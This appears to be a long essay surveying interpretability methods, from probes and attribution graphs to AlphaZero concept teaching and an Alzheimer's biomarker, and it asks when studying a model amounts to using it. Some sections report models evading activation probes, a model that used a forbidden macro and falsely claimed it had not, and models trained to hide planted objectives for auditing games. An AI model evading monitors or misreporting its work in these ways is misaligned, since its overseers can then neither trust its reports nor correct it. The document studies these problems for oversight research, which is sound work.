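Zhong and Raghunathan also examined publicly available models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They then confirmed some of this by running the models. These models are far larger than Gross and colleagues' transformers, but the findings are about fine-tuning, and the models probably learned most of what a microscope user would want to know, such as how proteins fold, before that stage. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed weights without subtracting a base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models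 and close to chance for others.

### Why splitting up the weights takes data

Parameter decomposition tries to divide all of a model's weights into parts that each do one job. The weights alone usually don't determine the division. For example, a matrix that returns its inputs a and b unchanged can be split into a part that passes on a and a part that passes on b, or equally well into a part that handles a + b and a part that handles a − b. If a and b are never both nonzero, the first split needs only one part at a time, while the second needs both. The first split is then simpler, but we can't tell that without knowing about the inputs.

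*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that tries to divide a model's weights into parts so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation this requires. Both run the model on data to find which parts it needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million weights. They remove parts that seem unnecessary, in random and deliberately damaging combinations, and adjust the division until the output changes little, which takes a great many forward passes. They then look at sample text to see what each part does.

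The researchers divided the model's weights into about 10,000 active parts, of which the model uses about 205 per token. When they partly removed the others at random, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27 per cent of its training. When they used 160 steps of optimization to choose the removals, its predictions were wrecked. The division describes the weights well enough for the researchers to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. But they had to run the model many times to produce it, and the model is some 6,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

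### Frontier models and their readers

Reading only the weights of a frontier model may reveal some of what changed between two versions but very little of the model's knowledge. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director admits being unable to predict from the workings of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems. The only way to find out is to run the model and count. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

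If the methods did scale, leaving the model off would prevent it from acting, responding to a researcher or carrying out any search its weights encode. But the weights might still mislead the person reading them, and true findings can have effects too. If researchers calculated a forecast from the weights, publishing it could start a run on a bank. Pearce and colleagues found patterns that fool a digit recogniser, which someone could use as an attack.

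Findings can also be used to change the model without a person as intermediary. ARC hopes to eventually train models on its estimates, adjusting the weights to lower the calculated risk of a rare disaster. Wu and colleagues have already trained small networks on such estimates. This kind of training might produce safer models, but Olah and his co-authors' warning about using an interpretability tool as a training signal also applies to it.

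Another AI model may also read the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read small networks from their raw weights, although its edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated evaluation. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to diagnose small transformers from their weights, on the grounds that methods based on activations can miss hidden behaviour unless researchers already know which inputs to try. People then read the second model's text, so they are exposed to that model rather than the one under study. The second model may also carry out some of the studied model's computation by simulating it. Weight oracles reach up to 99 per cent accuracy at simulating small transformers, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026). If a transformer contained a search, a sufficiently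 faithful simulation would carry out that search too.

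## Running a language model on chosen inputs to read its activations

Most interpretability researchers run a large model on text they have chosen and study its activations, because they can learn so little from the weights alone. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues reported the findings, including the Dallas experiment, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

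### From a pile of text to a dictionary of features

First, a computer runs the model over a large collection of text and saves the activations. Each forward pass gives the activations for every token in one passage. The largest run on Haiku used about 16 billion tokens, which would take 16 million passes at 1,000 tokens per passage. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, but if it produced 131,072 activations per token, as a 32-layer model might, storing them at two bytes each would take about four petabytes. The model generates no text at this stage, and no person looks at the files.

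The simplest thing to do with saved activations is to train a probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They run the model on 2,000 statements, one pass each, and look for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here h is the list of activations at some layer, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Finding w and b takes no further passes. To use the probe on a new statement, the researchers run the model once and get a single score.

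Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations, not causes. If the true statements were shorter than the false ones, the probe may be measuring length. Even when the activations encode the property, the model may not use it to produce its answer.

A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the saved activations, needs no labels. It addresses a difficulty with reading neurons directly: a model probably represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in several unrelated jobs. The autoencoder learns a long dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Its training lowers

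(reconstruction error)² + λ × (feature activity).

The first term keeps the sum accurate and the second keeps it short, with λ setting the balance between them.

For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues used a related method, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features predict the outputs of the model's MLP layers. This lets researchers calculate how one feature affects another. The dictionary had 30 million features, of which typically only a hundred or so are active at any one token. It only approximates the model. When the researchers substituted features for the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

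Someone then has to work out what the features mean. The software shows passages in which each feature is active and the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The passages come from public datasets, so the person labelling the features reads text that the model under study didn't write. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels proposed by an automated system, but generally found human labels more reliable. Labelling all 30 million features at a minute each would take one person about 250 working years, so researchers label only the ones that appear in a computation they want to understand.

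### Tracing an addition

In one such computation, Haiku completed the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The researchers ran the model forward once to see which features were active, then traced the answer back through those features using backward passes. Each backward pass starts from one number in the computation and calculates how much a small change in each earlier number would alter it. The tracing takes roughly one backward pass per active feature, or about 1,000 for a ten-token prompt with a hundred active features per token.

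The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are tokens, features and outputs and whose lines show how strongly one affects another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Software removes the least important points and lines, typically leaving a tenth of the points and a five-hundredth of the lines. The smaller graph still explains about four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explained. People then inspect the hundreds of remaining points and sort them into groups by hand.

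In the addition graph, one path computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Other paths estimate the total at around 92. Together, the paths produce the answer 95.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers checked it on Haiku itself by suppressing groups of features and running the model again. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. That would make sense if it had kept the rough size of the total and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into such coincidences. Each test takes about one forward pass, and a person sees the probabilities of the next token.

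Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Neuronpedia, groups at several organisations have since replicated the method, and people can make such graphs on a public website.

### More bits and less influence

Activation patching can take far more runs. Researchers might record a model's activations on the prompt about Oakland, then run the model on the prompt about Dallas, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with the recorded ones. They then measure how much the score for "Sacramento" rises. Repeating this at every layer and token shows where the model represents the state.

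For a model with 80 layers and prompts of 50 tokens, one map takes 80 × 50 = 4,000 forward passes, and maps for 100 prompts take 400,000. If each pass yields one 16-bit number, the experiment produces 6.4 million bits.

An ordinary reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the reply carries at most 500 × log₂ 100,000, or about 8,300 bits. The patching experiment uses 800 times as many passes and produces about 770 times as many bits, but only the reply could persuade someone to do something.

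The researchers decided in advance what each number on the map would mean. To put a message there, the model would have to control how its scores change under thousands of replacements it doesn't choose, and the reader would have to know the code. A misleading map would most likely lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion about the model. A reply, however, is in a language the reader already knows, and each word can build on the ones before it, so the model can use it to argue, reassure or plead.

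Computing time is no better a measure. As Ameisen and colleagues note, researchers can approximate the effect of patching with gradients, which come from a backward pass. This takes about three passes per prompt, so 300 passes could replace the 400,000. The maps would be less exact but about as persuasive.

A small number of bits doesn't guarantee safety either. If a company releases a model only when a probe for deception gives a low enough score, a single bit determines the release. Safety depends on whether the model can shape a message that its reader will understand. Everyone involved understands the probe's verdict, so relying on it is safe only if the model can't influence it.

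### Golden Gate Claude

Steering experiments sometimes involve reading text the model writes, but not always. When Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are often active at the line break, before the second line has begun. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features there, turned up a feature for "green" and measured how the probabilities for the last word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. This test needed only the probability of one word. But if a feature is supposed to represent a topic, the natural test is to turn it up and read what the model writes.

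Anthropic did this in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its public models. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) recounts that the researchers extracted millions of features from the model's middle layer, including one that was active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in text or pictures. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explains that the researchers turned features up and down to verify their interpretations. When they fixed the bridge feature at an artificially high value, the model brought the bridge into almost everything it wrote.

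Later in the week that the study came out, Anthropic opened the steered model to everyone on its website. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell someone who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model in which the cook wipes away any fog and pours melted chocolate over the bridge. A notice below the recipe warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses. Anthropic took the model down after 24 hours.

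The experiment and the demonstration used the same weights and the same kind of intervention, but in the demonstration strangers chose the prompts and received the replies. Readers of the study had already learned how the steered model behaved, but from examples the researchers had picked. On the website, nobody at Anthropic saw a reply before the user did.

If deployment means release, deployment began when the link appeared on the website. The public could already use Claude 3 Sonnet, so Anthropic was newly releasing only the intervention. If the model had been unreleased, Anthropic would have released it too by offering the same demonstration.

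If deployment means that somebody relies on the outputs, the answer is less obvious. Hardly any user can have wanted the toll advice, but Anthropic relied on the replies in a modest way, to show people what its interpretability research could do.

Exposure began earlier, when a researcher first read a paragraph that the steered model had written. The risk was tiny, since the topic was a bridge and the readers knew what they had done to the model. But Anthropic noted that the same technique can change the strength of features related to deception, criminal activity and dangerous computer code. Turning up one of those features may produce text that the model would never write in normal use, and researchers would learn little about that text from safety tests on the unsteered model. An interpretability experiment can therefore expose readers to worse output than the product does.

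### Sentences about activations

Golden Gate Claude's replies were at least plainly outputs. A newer method makes outputs and internals harder to tell apart. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a model. They leave one unchanged and take activations from it. The second, the verbalizer, learns to turn the activations at one token into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, learns to rebuild the activations from that text alone. If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ the rebuilt one, the verbalizer's reward is essentially

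−‖h − ĥ‖²,

so it does best when the text contains whatever the reconstructor needs.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training the verbalizer on summaries that another Claude model had written, which kept its explanations in more or less ordinary English.

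Each explanation is up to 500 tokens of text written by a retrained copy of the model under study, so it can carry about 8,300 bits, the same as the reply in the patching comparison. Although the method reads the model's internals, reading an explanation is much like reading a model's answer, and the explanations have some of the same faults. One explanation for the couplet about the carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an explanation's general themes are more reliable than its details, and that claims recurring over several tokens are more likely to be true. A reader can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself, but not a claim about the model's reasoning, so the researchers try to confirm claims about reasoning with other methods.

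Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the original model would not, because it is rewarded for conveying what the activations contain. This argument has some merit, but the reward doesn't penalize false sentences that don't make the reconstruction worse. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which suggests that the reward does little to remove them.

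The researchers also checked whether the two trained copies were using a hidden code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce such a code.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to change the model's activations by editing an explanation of them. For the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, and one of the resulting lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This is not far from a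 conversation, since the researchers read a description of the model's internal state, edited it and got a different verse back.

Related systems, called activation oracles, go further by answering questions such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some of these. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 per cent, and the oracles sometimes invented answers with great confidence.

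Researchers can further limit a model's output by choosing what reaches a person. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the explanations of Opus's activations at those tokens. The grader reduced up to 25,000 tokens of explanation per transcript to a yes or a no. The explanations showed signs that Opus recognised a test in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although it never mentioned this in writing, and in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations.

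In another experiment, an AI agent read the explanations. It had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and it could question the model and use the answers and explanations to choose its next prompt. With explanations but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. In an audit like this, people might read only the agent's final report. The model under study could then influence them only through the verbalizer and the agent, but nobody would have checked most of what passed between the two.

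### When findings decide what to train next

When developers use what they read in a model's activations to decide what to train next, those activations can influence the model itself or its successors.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the tool's explanations of the activations referred to Russian before that word came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, and they found such data when they searched. A developer who removed it would be changing the next model because of what the tool had shown. This seems safe enough, since people could check the faulty data directly, whether or not the tool was right about the activations.

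*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) considers a more direct link between inspecting a model's internal process and training it, in which people would reward the model for reaching decisions in the right way. This might catch faults, such as subtle discrimination, that are hard to spot in any single output. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* compares this approach to asking students to show their work. The 2018 paper's warning was about this kind of training, which it describes as "optimizing our model to look the way we want in our interface".

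Such training can go wrong even if the model isn't scheming. Suppose an activation h₁ equals 1 whenever a model is about to mislead a user, later layers use h₁ to produce the misleading answer, and a probe reads h₁. Developers then add the probe's reading to the error that training reduces. Training can bring h₁ down to 0 by making the model stop misleading people. It can also move the signal to another activation, h₂, and adjust the later layers to use that instead. The probe reads 0 either way. If users rate misleading answers more highly, training will favour the second solution.

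A laboratory can run into similar trouble even if it never uses the probe in training. Suppose the probe passes every honest model and catches 90 per cent of deceptive ones, and the developers keep training new models until one passes. If half the models they produce are deceptive, 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent, of those that pass will be deceptive. If 99 per cent are deceptive, the share rises to 0.099 / 0.109, or about 91 per cent. Passing the probe is therefore a fairly good reason to trust a model in the first case but almost none in the second, and the developers may not know which case they are in.

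*Neural Chameleons* (2025) shows that training can teach a model to evade probes on its activations, including probes not used in the training. The researchers produced this effect deliberately, so we can't infer from their result how often ordinary training would produce it by accident.

There is some evidence that a model in training will try to pass a check without doing what the check is meant to ensure. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview a programming task and told it not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Explanations of its activations suggested that it was trying to mislead whatever would grade the task, though its written reasoning never mentioned this. The check was on the model's output. If the grader had also read the activations, and its verdict had affected the reward, training would have put pressure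 on the activations too.

Developers now have more reason to act on what these tools show. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards catching misbehaviour in training and deployment and anticipating how training will shape future models. One reason for the shift is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

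A laboratory could partly protect itself by keeping one tool in reserve and using it only after training has finished. Since evasion can carry over to unfamiliar probes, the reserve tool should probably work quite differently from the tools in daily use, perhaps by reading weights instead of activations. If it found a problem and the developers retrained the model until the tool no longer detected it, the tool would quickly lose its independence, because they would be selecting models that pass its checks too.

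## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas found inside AlphaZero

Most of the research so far has taught people about the model under study, whereas microscope AI is meant to teach them about the world. Filan knew of no case of this in go, but there is now a possible case in chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar ideas in the activations of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Sharkey and colleagues cite the study as an example of microscope AI, though Tom McGrath is an author of both papers.

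AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search program uses these to explore continuations, running the network again on the positions it reaches. Google DeepMind trained the network only on games that AlphaZero played against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the network's activations.

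Hubinger would reject AlphaZero at his first step because it plays by searching. But AlphaZero meets Gurkenglas's condition almost perfectly, because it has learned only a board game. It can't represent a researcher reading its activations, let alone try to trick one. The study is therefore a good test of whether a microscope can teach people anything, but it can't show that the method would be safe with a model trained on human writing.

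### Contrasting good lines with bad ones

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps a player solve a task. They represent it as a direction in activation space, a list of weights v with one entry for each activation in a layer. Training a probe would require labelled examples, but they used AlphaZero's search in place of labels.

From a given position, the search produces a line of play that it rates best and other lines that it rates worse. If some idea motivates the best line, the positions along that line should score higher on v than those along a worse one. So the researchers required

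v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

after each move, where z⁺ holds the activations on the best line and z⁻ those on the worse line. Many directions satisfy this, and a computer picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. That tends to make most of the entries zero. (In practice there must be a minimum gap between the two scores, or a v made entirely of zeros would qualify.)

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On the best line, they are (3, 2) after the first move and (4, 5) after the second. On the worse line, they are (1, 2) and (2, 6). If the gap must be at least 1 after each move, the smallest possible v is (0.5, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 both times. The concept therefore depends only on the first activation.

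The layers the researchers used had 16,384 activations, enough that some directions will fit two lines by accident. The researchers therefore added worse lines that branch off from the best one a move or more later. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

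To make puzzles from a direction, v, Schut and colleagues searched from other positions and kept those in which the best line again scored higher on v than a worse one at every move. The puzzles in a set should therefore share an idea, even if nobody can name it. The researchers say these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and their method produces no written description.

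### Discarding 98 per cent of the candidates

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers started from positions where two versions of it chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was a much earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished network in less than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. For the remaining concepts they show, 50 passes through a small set of puzzles brought the student to a level that would have required 10,000 to 250,000 training steps by self-play.

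To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. They tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games consistently rebuilt it better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. Passing doesn't prove that an idea is new to people, since a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play might also pass.

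### Four players and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player. First they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's best lines. Finally they tried four new puzzles per concept, except that one player had 15 new puzzles instead of 16. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

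| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and has the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

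In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call the average improvement statistically significant, but a cruder test that counts only whether each score rose or fell is less decisive. If the lessons had no effect and each score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten would rise about 5 per cent of the time.

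All four grandmasters received the lessons, so there was no control group. The players may have just learned that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely look for surprising ideas. Their reasoning is only partly reassuring, because the player who improved most had just seen all 12 of their answers fail. They present the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

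### Where AlphaZero ran

The study used AlphaZero's outputs throughout. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives some more details of these runs.

| Step | What AlphaZero did | Where the result went |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting positions | Played 1,308 simulated games | Researchers kept positions where two versions disagreed |
| Finding a concept | Searched from a position and computed activations along each line | A program calculated the direction |
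| Choosing puzzles | Searched from many more positions | A program kept those that fitted the direction |
| Testing the student | Supplied move probabilities | Training adjusted the student's weights to match them |
| Testing novelty | Processed its own and grandmasters' games | A program compared the activations |
| Teaching people | Searched each puzzle, with up to 10,000 simulations | Grandmasters studied the best lines |
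| Marking | Chose a move in each puzzle | Researchers compared the players' moves with it |

Each simulation typically takes about one forward pass, so a single worked solution could take 10,000 passes. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, not activations or concept directions, and AlphaZero's moves are its ordinary output. The study also treated AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer, so the scores measure how often the players agreed with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as how well they played.

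The players therefore learned from AlphaZero's answers, and the researchers used its internals to help choose the questions. That choice may still have mattered a great deal, just as a teacher's choice of exercises can help students even when the answers are in the back of the book.

The student network provides some evidence on this, because the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. It improved much less than with the concept puzzles, so the answers alone don't explain its progress. But the student taught with concept puzzles also did better on random positions, so the method may partly be finding positions that are instructive in general rather than ones that teach a particular idea.

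Nobody ran this comparison with people. A second group of grandmasters would have to study AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard positions from the same games, chosen without looking at its activations. If they improved as much as the first group, there would be no reason to attribute the first group's progress to the use of AlphaZero's internals.

Ordinary chess engines already give people as many answers as they want, but many of these are hard to learn from. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences engines recommend are often too long and exact for most players to carry out. One remedy is to find reusable ideas behind the moves, which doesn't necessarily require looking inside the engine. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes a way to explain engine moves in words, without trying to reproduce the engine's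 internal reasoning, and tests whether the ideas hold in continuations the method hasn't seen.

To use AlphaZero more purely as a research instrument, the researchers would have to work out the idea themselves, explain it to the players and keep AlphaZero's solutions out of the lesson. Schut and colleagues instead suggest letting players try moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. This would probably teach the players more, but would also make AlphaZero more like a tutor.

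### Fragment lengths in blood

A medical example from January 2026 comes closer to separating the knowledge from the model. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports a study of Pleiades. The neuroscience company Prima Mente built Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights, and trained it on sequences of DNA and of methyl groups, chemical tags that affect how cells use their genes.

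Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. Prima Mente ran Pleiades on fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, then trained a second network to predict the diagnosis from Pleiades's activations. Pleiades can generate DNA sequences, much as a language model generates text, but this work used only its activations.

Goodfire wanted to know which information the second network used. Using probes, it found that the activations encoded both a fragment's length and its methylation. It then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to identify nine that accounted for most of the network's success. All nine closely tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to the disease.

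They tested the idea by building a classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the data, and combined them into a score using logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a simple probe.

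In a separate group of 25 people, the length classifier would score a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 95. Classifiers based only on methylation or only on the types of cell that the fragments came from reached 55 and 54 per cent, but their intervals overlap with the length classifier's. A combination of all three kinds of measurement reached 84 per cent. It did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it probably isn't picking up brain disease in general.

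Anyone with suitable sequencing data can now calculate the score without running Pleiades, even though some of the formula's length thresholds came from patterns in the model's activations. The formula isn't ready for patients. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected instead of the disease, and larger tests were under way when it published the result. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test specific ones in experiments and move towards regulatory approval.

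Studying the model's internals may not have been strictly necessary. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, and someone could have tried them on Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Goodfire describes its contribution as triage: the model helped researchers decide which hypothesis to test first. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire goes further and calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). "Major" seems premature for a result checked on 25 people.

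Still, the check was better in one important way than the one in the chess study, where AlphaZero supplied both the lesson and the correct answers to the test. Here, doctors rather than Pleiades had decided which of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, so the test could have revealed whether Pleiades had learned something false about the disease.

### Using the knowledge after the model is gone

If both companies deleted their models tomorrow, the grandmasters could still lure a pawn forward before sacrificing a queen, and a laboratory could still calculate Goodfire's score. On one view, this shows that neither activity is a deployment of the model. Nobody is running it, so it can't adapt its advice to the person who relies on it or respond to attempts to correct it.

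The opposing view is that relying on what a model learned counts as using the model, however people obtained that knowledge. If Pleiades had learned to rely on a quirk of one hospital's blood samples and nobody noticed, the formula would give patients wrong results just as the model would, even if the model was switched off once the formula had been extracted.

The student network shows that deleting the original can't be enough. The trained student reproduces many of AlphaZero's choices without AlphaZero, but only because researchers copied them into another network that people can't read. Copying a dangerous model this way could preserve much of the danger. Under the first view, people must therefore be able to examine the extracted knowledge as well as use it without the original model. Goodfire's formula, with its 11 measurements, easily meets this requirement. The chess ideas are a harder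 case because they now exist partly as a grandmaster's feel for certain positions, which the grandmaster may not be able to put into words.

But people often use knowledge they can't fully explain, and a test can justify that use. If a trial of 10,000 people confirmed Goodfire's formula, doctors would be trusting the trial, and it would matter little that the idea came from Pleiades. Only 25 people have been tested, so some of the confidence in the formula still comes from the fact that a capable model relied on fragment length. Reliance on the model shrinks as independent evidence accumulates.

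The evidence also has to cover the conditions in which people will use the knowledge. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess positions. It examines another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. An idea extracted from such a network could pass every test in standard chess and fail in the variant. Goodfire's formula likewise needs testing on people unlike the small groups tested so far.

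This seems to favour the first view for knowledge that people have tested thoroughly against evidence the model didn't supply. Even then, the model can influence which hypotheses researchers consider. Testing can expose false ones, but it doesn't show which true ones they passed over because the model's output led them elsewhere. A model with aims of its own could in principle steer a field this way even if every finding extracted from it was correct. Pleiades, which merely learned to predict biological sequences, shows no sign of this. Researchers can reduce the risk by also testing hypotheses that the model didn't favour, as Goodfire did to a small extent when it put methylation and cell type through the same selection process as fragment length.

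## Studying a model by talking to it

AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so the grandmasters had to work out its ideas from the lines of play it preferred. A language model can at least attempt an explanation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use this ability. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would talk with a chess player, notice that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and choose puzzles and explanations to suit.

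Kim and colleagues define agentic interpretability as a method in which the model takes the initiative in explaining itself over a conversation of several turns. The model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand it better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as probes and attribution graphs, which examine the model's internal parts.

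Agentic interpretability deliberately drops Byrnes's condition that a system not use information about how its outputs will affect people. The model is meant to choose its words for their effect on a particular person, and it succeeds if that person's beliefs change. Information about what a user doesn't understand helps the model explain it, but also helps the model predict which false statements the user won't catch.

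Kim, Neel Nanda and their colleagues accept much of this. They say the approach may not be the right tool for a model that deceives people successfully, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. In 2025, they thought most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use that period to catch up. They also expect conversation to be an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Results are also hard to reproduce, because each user's replies become part of the experiment. To give other people a document to criticise, they suggest asking the model for a summary at the end, though the model would write that document too.

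### Searching for planted behaviours

An auditing game is one way to find out how much people can learn by questioning a model. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and auditors who don't know the objective try to discover it. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 and used it to analyse eight auditing techniques.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made a larger set of targets. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country. They trained half of the models on sample conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked,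 so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A third model decided whether any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and each set of tools.

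| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose first words the auditors supplied | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the target itself | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

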